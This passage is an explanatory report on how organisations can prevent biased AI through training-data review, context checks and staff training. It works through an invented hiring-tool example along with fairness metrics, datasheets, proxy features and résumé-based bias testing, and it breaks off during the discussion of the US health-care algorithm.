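# Preventing biased and harmful AI in organisations: reviewing training data, checking fit with the setting, and training staff

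## What are these practices, and which failures are they meant to prevent?

Organisations use AI systems to rank job applicants, select patients for extra care, score loans and draft documents. These systems can treat one group worse than another even when nobody intended it. Three practices are meant to prevent this. Staff review the training data, which are the examples the system learned from. Before deployment, they also run a context check, which tests whether the system suits the setting where it will be used. Finally, the organisation trains both the people who build the system and those who use it.

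Official and industry guidance recommends much more than this. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) builds on a framework that condenses 52 guidance documents into 258 recommendations, and describes a large gap between what the documents recommend and what organisations do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of industry practitioners, similarly found that firms have adopted toolkits and guidelines but that the people who do the work often lack training and support.

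An invented example helps to distinguish the practices. A logistics company buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool uses a model, a mathematical function that turns an application into a score. The model gets its settings from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. These examples, called the training data, are the records of 40,000 people hired by the vendor's earlier clients, mostly call centres. Each record has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Here, the label is the rating a manager gave the person after a year. The vendor is the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the system. The logistics company is the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work.

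The vendor could also have started from a general-purpose model, which is trained on very broad data and can do many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. The vendor would then probably have fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for the specific job.

### Four ways the ranking can go wrong

The 40,000 records may include too few people from some groups. If the call centres employed hardly anyone over fifty, the model has few examples of older workers to learn from, and its scores for older applicants will be less reliable. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this representation bias. They point out that it can occur even when the sample matches the population, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply only about 5% of the examples, which may be too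 few. Hiring data usually also lack information on how rejected applicants would have performed, and here nobody has a manager's rating for the people the call centres turned down.

The vendor's accuracy figure may not reveal a gap in the training data, since the test data often have the same gap. Suresh and Guttag report that darker-skinned women appeared in 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common collections of test photographs for face analysis. A product could do badly on those women and still score well overall.

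Now suppose the records cover everyone, but the call-centre managers rated women lower than men for the same work. The model learns to predict ratings, so it also rates women lower for the same work. A rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another (here, how good someone is at the job). Random errors in a proxy average out with enough data, but an error that differs between groups doesn't. Such an error needn't come from ill will. If supervisors watch one group of workers more closely, they will record more mistakes in that group. Even a perfectly accurate label can reflect a firm's past practices. In a firm that seldom promoted women, whether someone was "promoted within two years" depended partly on those practices, not only on how well they did the job.

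Suresh and Guttag use a hypothetical example to show why it matters which of these problems a model has. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from human ratings, and it underrates women. He also collects many more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because the new records contain the same skewed ratings. The framework describes building a model as a chain of functions. One function draws the sample and others turn reality into recorded features and labels, so fixing the sampling function does not correct a fault in the labelling function.

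The logistics company wants to rank applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs, not call-centre jobs, and a model that works well for its intended use (the task, users, population and conditions for which the vendor designed and tested it) may be worthless for that. The task can change as well as the population. Courts, for example, have used scores built to predict reoffending to help decide how long a sentence should be. In hiring, a vendor might intend a ranking only to suggest the order in which recruiters read applications, but a busy personnel department might use it to reject everyone below a cutoff. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, describes this shift from assisting people to replacing them as a frequent form of misuse.

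Even a well-built hiring tool will rank some people wrongly, and the recruiter then has to catch the mistake. Suppose the tool ranks a strong applicant 180th out of 200. A recruiter with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, will trust the ranking and leave the applicant's file unopened. Testing the model alone therefore can't establish how hiring will turn out, because the decision depends on both the model and the recruiter.

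### Which practice reaches which failure, and who can act

| Failure | In the hiring case | Practice aimed at it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample omits people | Hardly any records of people over fifty | Data review, and training for the people who build the tool | Mainly the provider |
| The label records past prejudice | Managers rated women lower for equal work | Data review, and training for the people who build the tool | Mainly the provider; the deployer can ask what the label was |
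| The tool meets a population or task it was not built for | A call-centre tool ranks warehouse supervisors | Context check | Mainly the deployer, using what the provider discloses |
| Recruiters accept bad rankings | A strong applicant at place 180 goes unread | Training for the people who use the tool | The deployer and each recruiter |

The boundaries between these practices are less sharp than a table makes them look. A context check can catch a bad sample if the company measures the tool's performance on its own cases (local validation) and breaks the results down by group. It is much less likely to catch a prejudiced label. If the company's managers share the prejudice of the call-centre managers, the tool's scores will agree with the company's records, and the check won't reveal the problem.

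The vendor, the company and the recruiter also differ in what they can do. The vendor holds the training data and chose the label. The company usually can't inspect the data, but it can ask for documentation, refuse to buy without it, and decide what the ranking is for. An individual recruiter can read a file and overrule a score, but someone who handles thirty applications a month can't realistically notice that the tool shortlists one group less often than another. Only the company, or the vendor if it gets the results back, can see that pattern.

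These positions shift when the company fine-tunes the tool on its own past hires, because it then has its own training data to review. They shift further with general-purpose models. The vendor may know little about the data such a model was originally trained on, and a recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five has created an untested ranking tool with no hiring label to inspect. Employers can still face legal claims over tools they bought rather than built. According to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), plaintiffs in the United States generally sue the employer, not the vendor, when a tool screens out one group disproportionately.

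### Bias in outcomes and bias in errors

The word "bias" covers two findings, and a tool can show either one without the other. Bias in outcomes means one group gets the good result less often. Bias in errors means the tool is wrong about one group more often, or wrong in a way that hurts that group more.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and the tool shortlists 600 from A and 420 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, comes from 1978 guidelines. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the federal agency for job discrimination, enforcement agencies will generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact". The tool's ratio is below that threshold.

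The rule may be withdrawn. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law, and the National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected their final withdrawal for November 2026. The statute behind the guidelines remains in force, and the rule's calculation is useful even if the rule is withdrawn.

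The four-fifths ratio is crude, though, because it ignores sample size. Selection rates of 60% and 42% could fairly easily differ by chance with 50 applicants in each group (p is about 0.07), but not with 1,000 in each. The guidelines allow for this, and for unusual applicant pools. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) observe in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. A tool that shortlisted 95% of group A and 80% of group B would pass with a ratio of 0.84, although it rejected people from B at four times the rate. They add that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find unlawful discrimination, because courts give more weight to significance tests and an employer can still argue that the practice is a business necessity.

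The ratio doesn't show whether the people the company turned away could have done the job, which is what the company most wants to know. The two applicant pools below both produce 60% and 42%.

| | Pool 1, group A | Pool 1, group B | Pool 2, group A | Pool 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 | 600 | 360 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 450 | 300 | 540 | 324 |
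| Unqualified and shortlisted | 150 | 120 | 60 | 96 |
| Share of qualified people rejected | 10% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 75% | 71% | 90% | 77% |

In pool 1 the tool's errors are heavily biased against group B, whose qualified applicants it rejects four times as often as group A's. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the usual measure of this bias, the equal opportunity difference, which is the percentage of qualified applicants accepted in one group minus the percentage accepted in the other. In pool 1 it is 60% for group B minus 90% for group A, or minus 30 percentage points. In pool 2 it is zero because the tool accepts qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and the gap in outcomes comes from the difference in how many applicants are qualified.

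Pool 2 doesn't show that the company's tool is unbiased. Someone had to decide who counts as qualified, and in practice that decision relies on a recorded label. If the label is the managers' ratings, a tool that copies the managers' prejudice perfectly makes no errors by that standard, and the error gap is zero. The error comparison is only as good as the label, which is one reason data review is still needed even when the test results look fine.

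### When fairness measures conflict

In the last row for pool 2, a shortlisted applicant from group A has a 90% chance of being qualified, while one from group B has only a 77% chance. This is a new problem, because a recruiter who noticed the difference would have a reason to discount applicants from B.

The vendor could try to raise the qualified share of B's shortlist to 90% while still rejecting only 10% of B's qualified applicants. The tool could then shortlist only 36 unqualified people from B, down from 96. That is 5.6% of B's unqualified applicants, compared with 15% of A's, so the error rates would no longer match. B's shortlist would also shrink to 360 people, lowering the selection-rate ratio from 0.70 to 0.60. Equalising the selection rates would instead mean shortlisting 600 people from B, of whom at most 360 could be qualified.

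No cleverer model would escape this, short of a perfect one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties the quantities together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. PPV is the share of the shortlist that is qualified, FNR is the share of qualified people who are rejected, and FPR is the share of unqualified people who are shortlisted. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

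Chouldechova was working on a dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart the score could not have satisfied both tests. (Reoffending is itself a doubtful label, since what the records usually hold is a new arrest.)

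Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions: a score means the same probability in each group, qualified people get the same average score in each group, and unqualified people do too. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so going back to human recruiters would not help. Requiring equal selection rates would not resolve the conflict either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal selection rates conflict both with equal error rates and with scores that mean the same in each group.

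How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the gap between the groups' base rates. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that many models come close to satisfying several measures at once if one tolerates small differences between groups, even when base rates differ moderately. In the hiring example, if 54% of group B were qualified instead of 36%, the error rates of pool 2 would give shortlists that were 90% and 88% qualified, a difference few employers would worry about. But with base rates of 60% and 36%, the company has to choose which measure to satisfy.

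The choice depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equalising missed cases for a screening test that leads to a second look, and false alarms for a decision to detain someone, though it presents the first as a possibility. A shortlist is closer to the screening test. If the tool rejects a qualified person, they lose the chance of a job, whereas if it lets an unqualified person through, the company spends time on an extra interview. This is a reason to look first at how often the tool rejects qualified people in each group. The selection-rate ratio still belongs alongside that figure, because it is the one measure that doesn't require labels showing who was qualified.

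## How is training data reviewed?

A reviewer works through the data in roughly the order in which people created them, checking where the records came from, whom they cover, what the label means and who assigned it, what can be inferred from the other columns, and how many records are wrong. The reviewer then records the findings and decides what to do with the data. In the hiring case, the vendor does most of this work, but the logistics company also has things to review, even if it buys a general-purpose model and sees none of the training data.

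### Where the data came from

The reviewer starts by tracing each batch of records to its source and checking that the organisation is allowed to use the records. For the vendor, that means finding out which clients supplied the personnel files, what the contracts allow, and what the employees knew at the time. For example, a client may have shared its files for a staffing analysis but never agreed to their use in a hiring product.

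Data that anyone can download need the same check. Ciston (2025) warns in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* that simply downloading some datasets can create legal liability, and that a new use can raise consent problems even if the original use was fine. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used text collections.

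Industry groups are trying to standardise the records that describe datasets. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the kinds of information that a consortium of companies wants to accompany every dataset, including its source, later history, legal rights, privacy needs, age and intended use. In May 2026, OASIS invited public comment on a draft technical format that would let software check such records automatically (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

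Missing records are easy to overlook. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a proposal for drug-discovery models, recommends that developers record why cases are missing as well as where the existing ones came from. The hiring data lack rejected applicants and everyone who quit before the first-year rating. If the shift pattern drove out most parents of young children, those who remain in the data are an unusual selection, and reviewers could not discover this from the spreadsheet alone, even though all 40,000 rows are complete.

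### Who is in the data, and whether there are enough of them

Next, the reviewer compares the make-up of the data with the population the system will serve. For the logistics company, that means applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs, rather than the national population or the staff of a call centre. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) recommends checking how each group is distributed across the dataset and whether values are missing more often for some groups. For example, employment histories might be complete for most people but patchy for those who worked abroad. The data would then contain less information about them, even if the number of them in the dataset seemed adequate.

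Having some members of a group in the data is different from having enough of them to measure anything. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls the first coverage and the second sufficiency. Suppose 500 of the 40,000 workers are over fifty, and the vendor holds back a random tenth of all records for testing. That leaves about 50 older workers in the test set. If the tool is wrong about five of them, the measured error rate is 10%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

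margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the measured error rate and n is the number of people. With 50 people the margin is about 8 points, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. With 1,000 people it is about 2 points. If the tool's error rate for younger workers were 6%, a test on 50 older workers couldn't show whether the tool was worse for them, better or the same. (The formula is itself rough for so few people. A more careful method gives a range of about 4% to 21%, which is no more helpful.)

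The margin of error is wider for the mistake that matters most in hiring, rejecting qualified people, because only qualified people count towards that rate. If 25 of the 50 people are qualified, the margin around a 10% rate grows to about 12 percentage points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many people.

When a group is scarce, the vendor has to choose between training on its members and testing on them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving priority to testing. The researchers trained models on eight combinations of dataset and group, deleting increasing shares of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In most cases, the error gap between groups hardly changed. In a task using US census data to predict high incomes, the model's rate of recognising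 high earners was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting 80% of the women raised this gap only to 9 points, but deleting all of them raised it to 21. The researchers warn against using these results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. For the vendor, the results suggest moving perhaps 400 of the 500 older workers into the test set, which would cut the margin from 8 points to 3 and still leave 100 for training.

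### What the label measures, and who assigned it

The reviewer then writes down in plain words what the label records and what the organisation wants to know, and looks for ways the two could differ for one group. The best-known failure of this kind is a health-care algorithm that used spending to measure medical need.

Checking labels deserves more time than counting how many people from each group are in the data. In the same census data, Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training set as low earners. The gap rose from 8 to 21 points, which was as much damage as leaving out every woman had done.

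They advise finding several possible labels and comparing them. The call centres may have recorded how many customer problems each worker solved, how often callers complained, and whether the worker was still there after two years. If women solve as many problems as men but get lower ratings from managers, the ratings are suspect. The comparison is useful only if the labels have different flaws. "Promoted within two years" would add little, because the same managers probably decided the promotions.

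Ceccon and colleagues also offer a statistical warning sign for skewed labels. They train a model on the data and measure how often it ranks people with a good label above people with a bad one, both within each group and across groups. Skewed labels should make this sorting harder for the group they affect. When the researchers deliberately flipped labels, the measure rose in nearly all the datasets, but barely in the COMPAS data on reoffending. They give no threshold for how large a gap is too large. They concede that it may be impossible to tell a skewed label from a real difference between groups from the numbers alone, so someone who knows the work has to judge what the label means.

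The reviewer also finds out how many people assigned the labels, what instructions they had and what they knew about the person or text they were labelling, and then has two people label the same sample independently. Raw agreement can overstate their consistency because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two managers rate the same 100 workers, each calls 80 of them good and 20 poor, and they agree on 84. If they had assigned those ratings at random, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

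Low agreement between raters usually means the instructions are vague or the task is ill-defined. Even when agreement is high, the labels may be biased, because managers who share a prejudice will agree with each other. In the call centres, each manager probably rated only their own staff, so agreement can't be measured. The vendor could instead check whether the gap between men's and women's ratings is similar under every manager. If the gap is large under some managers and absent under others, differences in the work are a less likely explanation.

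### Why deleting the sex or race column does not remove bias

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) judges that deleting the column that records sex or race is generally not enough to prevent bias, because other columns carry the same information. Researchers call this practice "fairness through unawareness".

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose managers rate women 5 points lower than men for equal work, and a career break has no effect on how well anyone works. Women make up 80% of the people with a career break and 40% of the people without one. On average, then, people with a break have ratings 4 points below what they deserve, and everyone else has ratings 2 points below. A model that never sees the sex column will still learn to subtract 2 points for a career break, because doing so makes its predictions of the ratings more accurate. (It will do the same to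 men with career breaks.)

A reviewer can measure how much the other columns reveal about sex by training a second model to predict it from them. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the model correctly picks out the woman when given one random woman and one random man. Guessing scores 0.5, and always being right scores 1. Ceccon and colleagues got 0.93 for sex in the census data, 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data and more than 0.99 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) calculate the AUC as a standard property of their 44 datasets. It helped predict the effect of all seven bias-reduction methods they tried.

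Résumés can reveal an applicant's gender even after heavy editing. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, worked with 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms and matched men with women of similar education and experience. They deleted names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. A simple model based on word counts could still tell men from women with an AUC of 0.75, and a stronger language model reached 0.82. They had to delete the 40,000 most revealing features to bring the AUC close to 0.5, the level of guessing, but their screening tool had already begun to perform worse once the AUC fell below about 0.7.

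Current language models can infer ethnicity and gender from anonymised résumés without any special training. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave language models résumés without names and found that they identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Languages were the strongest cue, and without them one model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Other details can also reveal an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave every applicant the same language line, and their models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender remained recoverable even from AI-written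 German résumés after the researchers had anonymised them and neutralised gendered wording.

A reviewer who finds a strong proxy for sex should check whether the job requires it before deciding to delete it. In Parasurama and Sedoc's data, "ballet" was among the words most typical of women and "forklift" among those most typical of men. A warehouse supervisor may well need to know about forklifts but doesn't need to know about ballet. Which features the job requires will differ between a warehouse and a call centre.

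Deleting the column everywhere also makes bias harder to find, because nobody can compare selection rates or error rates for men and women without knowing who belongs to which group. The usual solution is to keep the column away from the model but hold it in a separate file for testing, as Ceccon and colleagues did in their experiments, within legal limits on using such data. Often the file doesn't exist. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, note that dataset creators may lack this information for reasons that include the privacy of the people in the dataset. A vendor can then ask workers to volunteer it, or settle for totals, such as each client's overall share of women. Totals help with the comparison of make-up, but they can't show which people the tool misjudges.

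### Errors, duplicates and material that should not be there

Data faults that don't involve any particular group can still make every later test misleading. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which researchers use to train and test software that sorts documents into 16 types. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of the types, so the auditors had to write their own before they could identify errors. By those definitions, about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best published model had an error rate of 1.2% when marked against the dataset's labels, far below the error rate of the labels themselves.

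About 35% of the test pages also had an exact or near copy in the training data, so a good score partly reflected memorisation. The hiring data could have the same fault if someone worked at two call centres and appears once in each set. Software finds exact copies by giving each file a short fingerprint and matching the fingerprints. Near copies need a looser search, followed by a closer check. *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of medical images, advises confirming apparent copies byte by byte and comparing their labels separately. If two copies of one record have different labels, at least one label is wrong.

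Larson and Leach also found that models could use a shortcut, the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on 92% of the pages. A model given only features of those codes sorted 69% of the documents correctly, and removing the codes lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 points. Personnel numbers could provide a similar shortcut in the hiring data if they reveal which site someone worked at and one site's manager gave generous ratings.

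Nearly 16,000 documents also contained sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. The auditors replaced these details with invented ones, and on 445 résumés this changed none of a model's predictions. Reviewers also check free text, such as managers' comments, for insults, threats and illegal material. A word filter helps but isn't enough on its own, because it will flag a worker's complaint about a slur as well as the slur itself.

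Few organisations will read 400,000 records, and Ciston observes that datasets are often far too large to check by hand, but a random sample can give a useful estimate of the error rate. By the formula above, checking 400 of the tobacco pages would have estimated the overall label error rate to within about 3 percentage points. But the sample would have included only about 25 letters, the worst category, so the margin for letters would have been 18 points. It is better to sample each category and each group of people separately.

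### Recording the results and deciding what to do

The most influential format for recording this is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Its questions fall into seven parts. The right-hand column below gives some answers the hiring vendor might write.

| Part | Main questions | The hiring data |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why does the dataset exist, and who made it and paid for it? | To build a ranking tool for call centres |
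| Composition | What is each record, how many are there, what is missing, and which groups appear? | 40,000 hired workers, 500 of them over fifty, and no rejected applicants |
| Collection | How, when and from whom did the data come? Did people know and consent? | Exports from clients' personnel systems; consent unclear for two clients |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did anyone change, and does the raw version survive? | Managers' five-point ratings, reduced to "good" and "poor" |
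| Uses | What has the dataset served for, and what should nobody use it for? | Not for other occupations without new tests |
| Distribution | Who else may have it, and on what terms? | Nobody outside the vendor |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, how often, and how long may the data stay on file? | A named data manager, with yearly updates |

Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and want developers to read them before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating datasheets, since much of the benefit is supposed to come from thinking through the answers. In trials with product teams at two technology companies, people tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in a separate section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. A datasheet records what a dataset's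 makers knew and chose to disclose, which doesn't prove what the dataset contains.

Companies have adapted the format. For *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) worked with 12 teams at a large technology company to write 22 summaries, which they used to develop a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset. Writing a summary led one team to consider why so many values in its dataset were "unknown". The current official effort in the United States is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) meant as the basis for a voluntary international standard. In it, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) recommend describing who labelled the data, how the labellers' agreement was assessed, and what share of the data, if any, is synthetic.

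The reviewer can then fix the data, restrict their use or reject them. Duplicates, stray codes and typing errors are fixable. Having too few people over fifty in the sample can justify a restriction, such as a warning that the vendor has not established how well the tool works for them. Rejection makes sense when nobody can establish where the data came from or whether the organisation may use them. Simson and colleagues excluded 11 partly documented datasets from their collection because of problems such as dubious origin and restricted access. Rejection also makes sense when the label is wrong and no better one exists. If the managers' ratings are skewed and the call centres recorded nothing else, the vendor shouldn't use these data to rank people.

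### What a buyer can review when the training data are hidden

The logistics company may build its own ranking system on a general-purpose language model instead of using the specialist tool. It will almost certainly never see that model's training data. *ReuScope* says that, in general, the possible checks depend on access to the data, the predictions and the training process. The company has only the predictions, so it can review the model's answers, along with the supplier's documents and any data it adds itself.

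Supplier documents vary, and a supplier could follow the NIST draft's basic template for models without disclosing anything about its training data. That template requires only information that identifies the model, and the entry on training is optional. The template for datasets requires more, particularly in its detailed version, where the supplier must describe what the data contain and how the dataset was built. A buyer should therefore ask for the dataset document as well as the model document, and for test results by group.

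Suppliers often refuse to share their training data, citing trade secrecy. *Beyond survivorship bias* suggests ways around this, including confidential review, an independent audit, and blinded tests in which an outsider supplies the cases. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes research on cryptographic methods that could let a supplier prove statistical facts about its training data without revealing any examples. An ordinary buyer today has more to gain from asking for an auditor's report.

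The whole review applies to any data the company uses for fine-tuning, which is often small enough to check record by record. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) describes an audit of synthetic speech recordings and their accompanying written notes. The audit checks that each item has its identifier and required fields, links every recording to its source and transcript, records who or what produced each quality flag, tests for leaks and mismatched versions, and lists the licences. The auditors reviewed 113 items and found one note with an empty field. Some records in the wider project contained deliberate errors for testing, and the project excluded them from the data meant for faithful training. A company that plants mistakes to test its staff or software also needs to keep those records out of such data.

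Small datasets also raise the sample-size problem again. If the logistics company fine-tunes on 600 past hires and 5% of them were over fifty, it has only 30 older workers to split between training and testing.

Many workplace systems also search the company's files before the model answers and add the passages they find to the question. These files are not training data, but they can bias answers too. For example, if the search finds a 2011 job description that asks warehouse supervisors for ten years of unbroken service, the model may mark down everyone who took a career break, whatever it learned in training. A reviewer lists the files that the search can reach, removes outdated ones, gives each remaining file an owner and a review date, and checks who has permission to see it. The reviewer should also enter questions that recruiters really ask and read the results, because a bad document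 affects far more answers if it appears at the top.

Finally, the company can test the model's answers. The standard method is to take a résumé, change only the details that signal the applicant's group, and compare the results. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) does this openly, by using names common among Black or white men and women, and more subtly, by adding an award or a role in an organisation that hints at the applicant's group. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six groups. In all ten combinations of model and assigned role, salary estimates for the male versions were 1% to 3% higher on average. On a salary of $40,000, that is roughly $400 to $1,100, a difference that a recruiter looking at one applicant at a time would not notice. Differences by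 race were less consistent from model to model.

The design of a test can make a model look biased when it isn't. Chen and Xiao had language models choose between pairs of equally qualified applicants. When they forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio for one comparison was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as equal, and the apparent bias disappeared. The models' scores out of 100 for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points.

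Tan and colleagues allowed ties and swapped the order of the résumés, and still found that 18 models tended to favour cues associated with Chinese and white men. The two studies don't quite conflict, because Tan and colleagues tested more models, in Singapore, with applicants who had small weaknesses, so scores could vary more. The applicants in Chen and Xiao's Australian study met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, which left little variation in which a bias could appear. A company can't rely on either result and has to test its own model with its own instructions and job adverts, allowing ties, reversing the order of the résumés, and including some borderline applicants.

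Even a well-designed test of this kind will not detect that a model marks down career breaks, because every version of a résumé describes the same career and is marked down equally. To find that fault, the company needs results for real applicants, whose careers differ.

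## Does reviewing or improving the data make systems less biased?

Data review can fail because reviewers miss the problem, because fixing the data doesn't change the model, or because changing the model doesn't change what happens to people. Small studies have looked at whether reviewers notice problems. Experiments on repairing data are more common, and their results are mixed. Reduced harm is the hardest to establish, and even the best-known success, the correction of a US health-care algorithm, leaves open whether harm fell.

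### Do reviewers notice more problems?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps people who are seeing a dataset for the first time. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it. Boyd told them that a chain of jewellery shops wanted to use face recognition to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour, and gave them 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who looked white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone then spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud about whether and how to use the data, and Boyd recorded who raised an ethical issue before being asked about one.

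Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an issue, compared with four of the 12 without. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with so few people, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if datasheets made no difference (p ≈ 0.22). It is more persuasive that four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Another participant had been dismissing many of its questions as irrelevant, then reached one about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. Nobody had, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

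Asking people directly also led them to name problems. Boyd interviewed everyone afterwards and eventually asked whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, 22 of the 23 had named at least one, and the other had received a datasheet but never opened it. An organisation could therefore get part of the benefit just by asking, though Boyd warns that people may start to answer "no" automatically if they hear the same question at every meeting.

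Noticing a problem doesn't mean knowing what to do about it. Two participants considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people to make up for the missing dark-skinned ones. One of them then thought better of it, because facial features differ too. Participants also disagreed about what a balanced dataset would look like. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, some the US population, and some wanted equal numbers from each group. Nobody trained a model, so the experiment can't show whether the people who noticed more would have built something better. (A field experiment with about 400 engineers, which the section on training builders covers, did look at what people built.)

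Boyd's participants also had a good datasheet, written by Boyd, which stated that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male. Datasheets written at work may be much less helpful. Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company before and after asking them to answer all 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used. Only one of the 11 datasheets the researchers analysed was consistently detailed. Five people gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. People who didn't know an answer often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and they typically didn't ask a colleague.

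The practitioners thought documentation would help them find datasets and spare them questions from new colleagues, and some said the exercise had made them think. But they didn't connect the documentation questions with preventing harm until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. They also had little reason to spend time on documentation, and one said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

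Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets themselves. They gave practitioners every question at once in a Word document, whereas the inventors of datasheets want teams to adapt the questions and build them into their normal work. Even so, the interviews point to a weakness, because a hurried writer who sees the form as paperwork may well leave out the facts that would alert a reader. Many practitioners also wanted software to fill in the answers, which the inventors of datasheets oppose.

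### Correcting a label: the US health algorithm

The clearest evidence that repairing the data can change a model comes from a case where the label was the problem. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm didn't use race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year, a proxy for how much care the patient would need.

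The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for the extra-care programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

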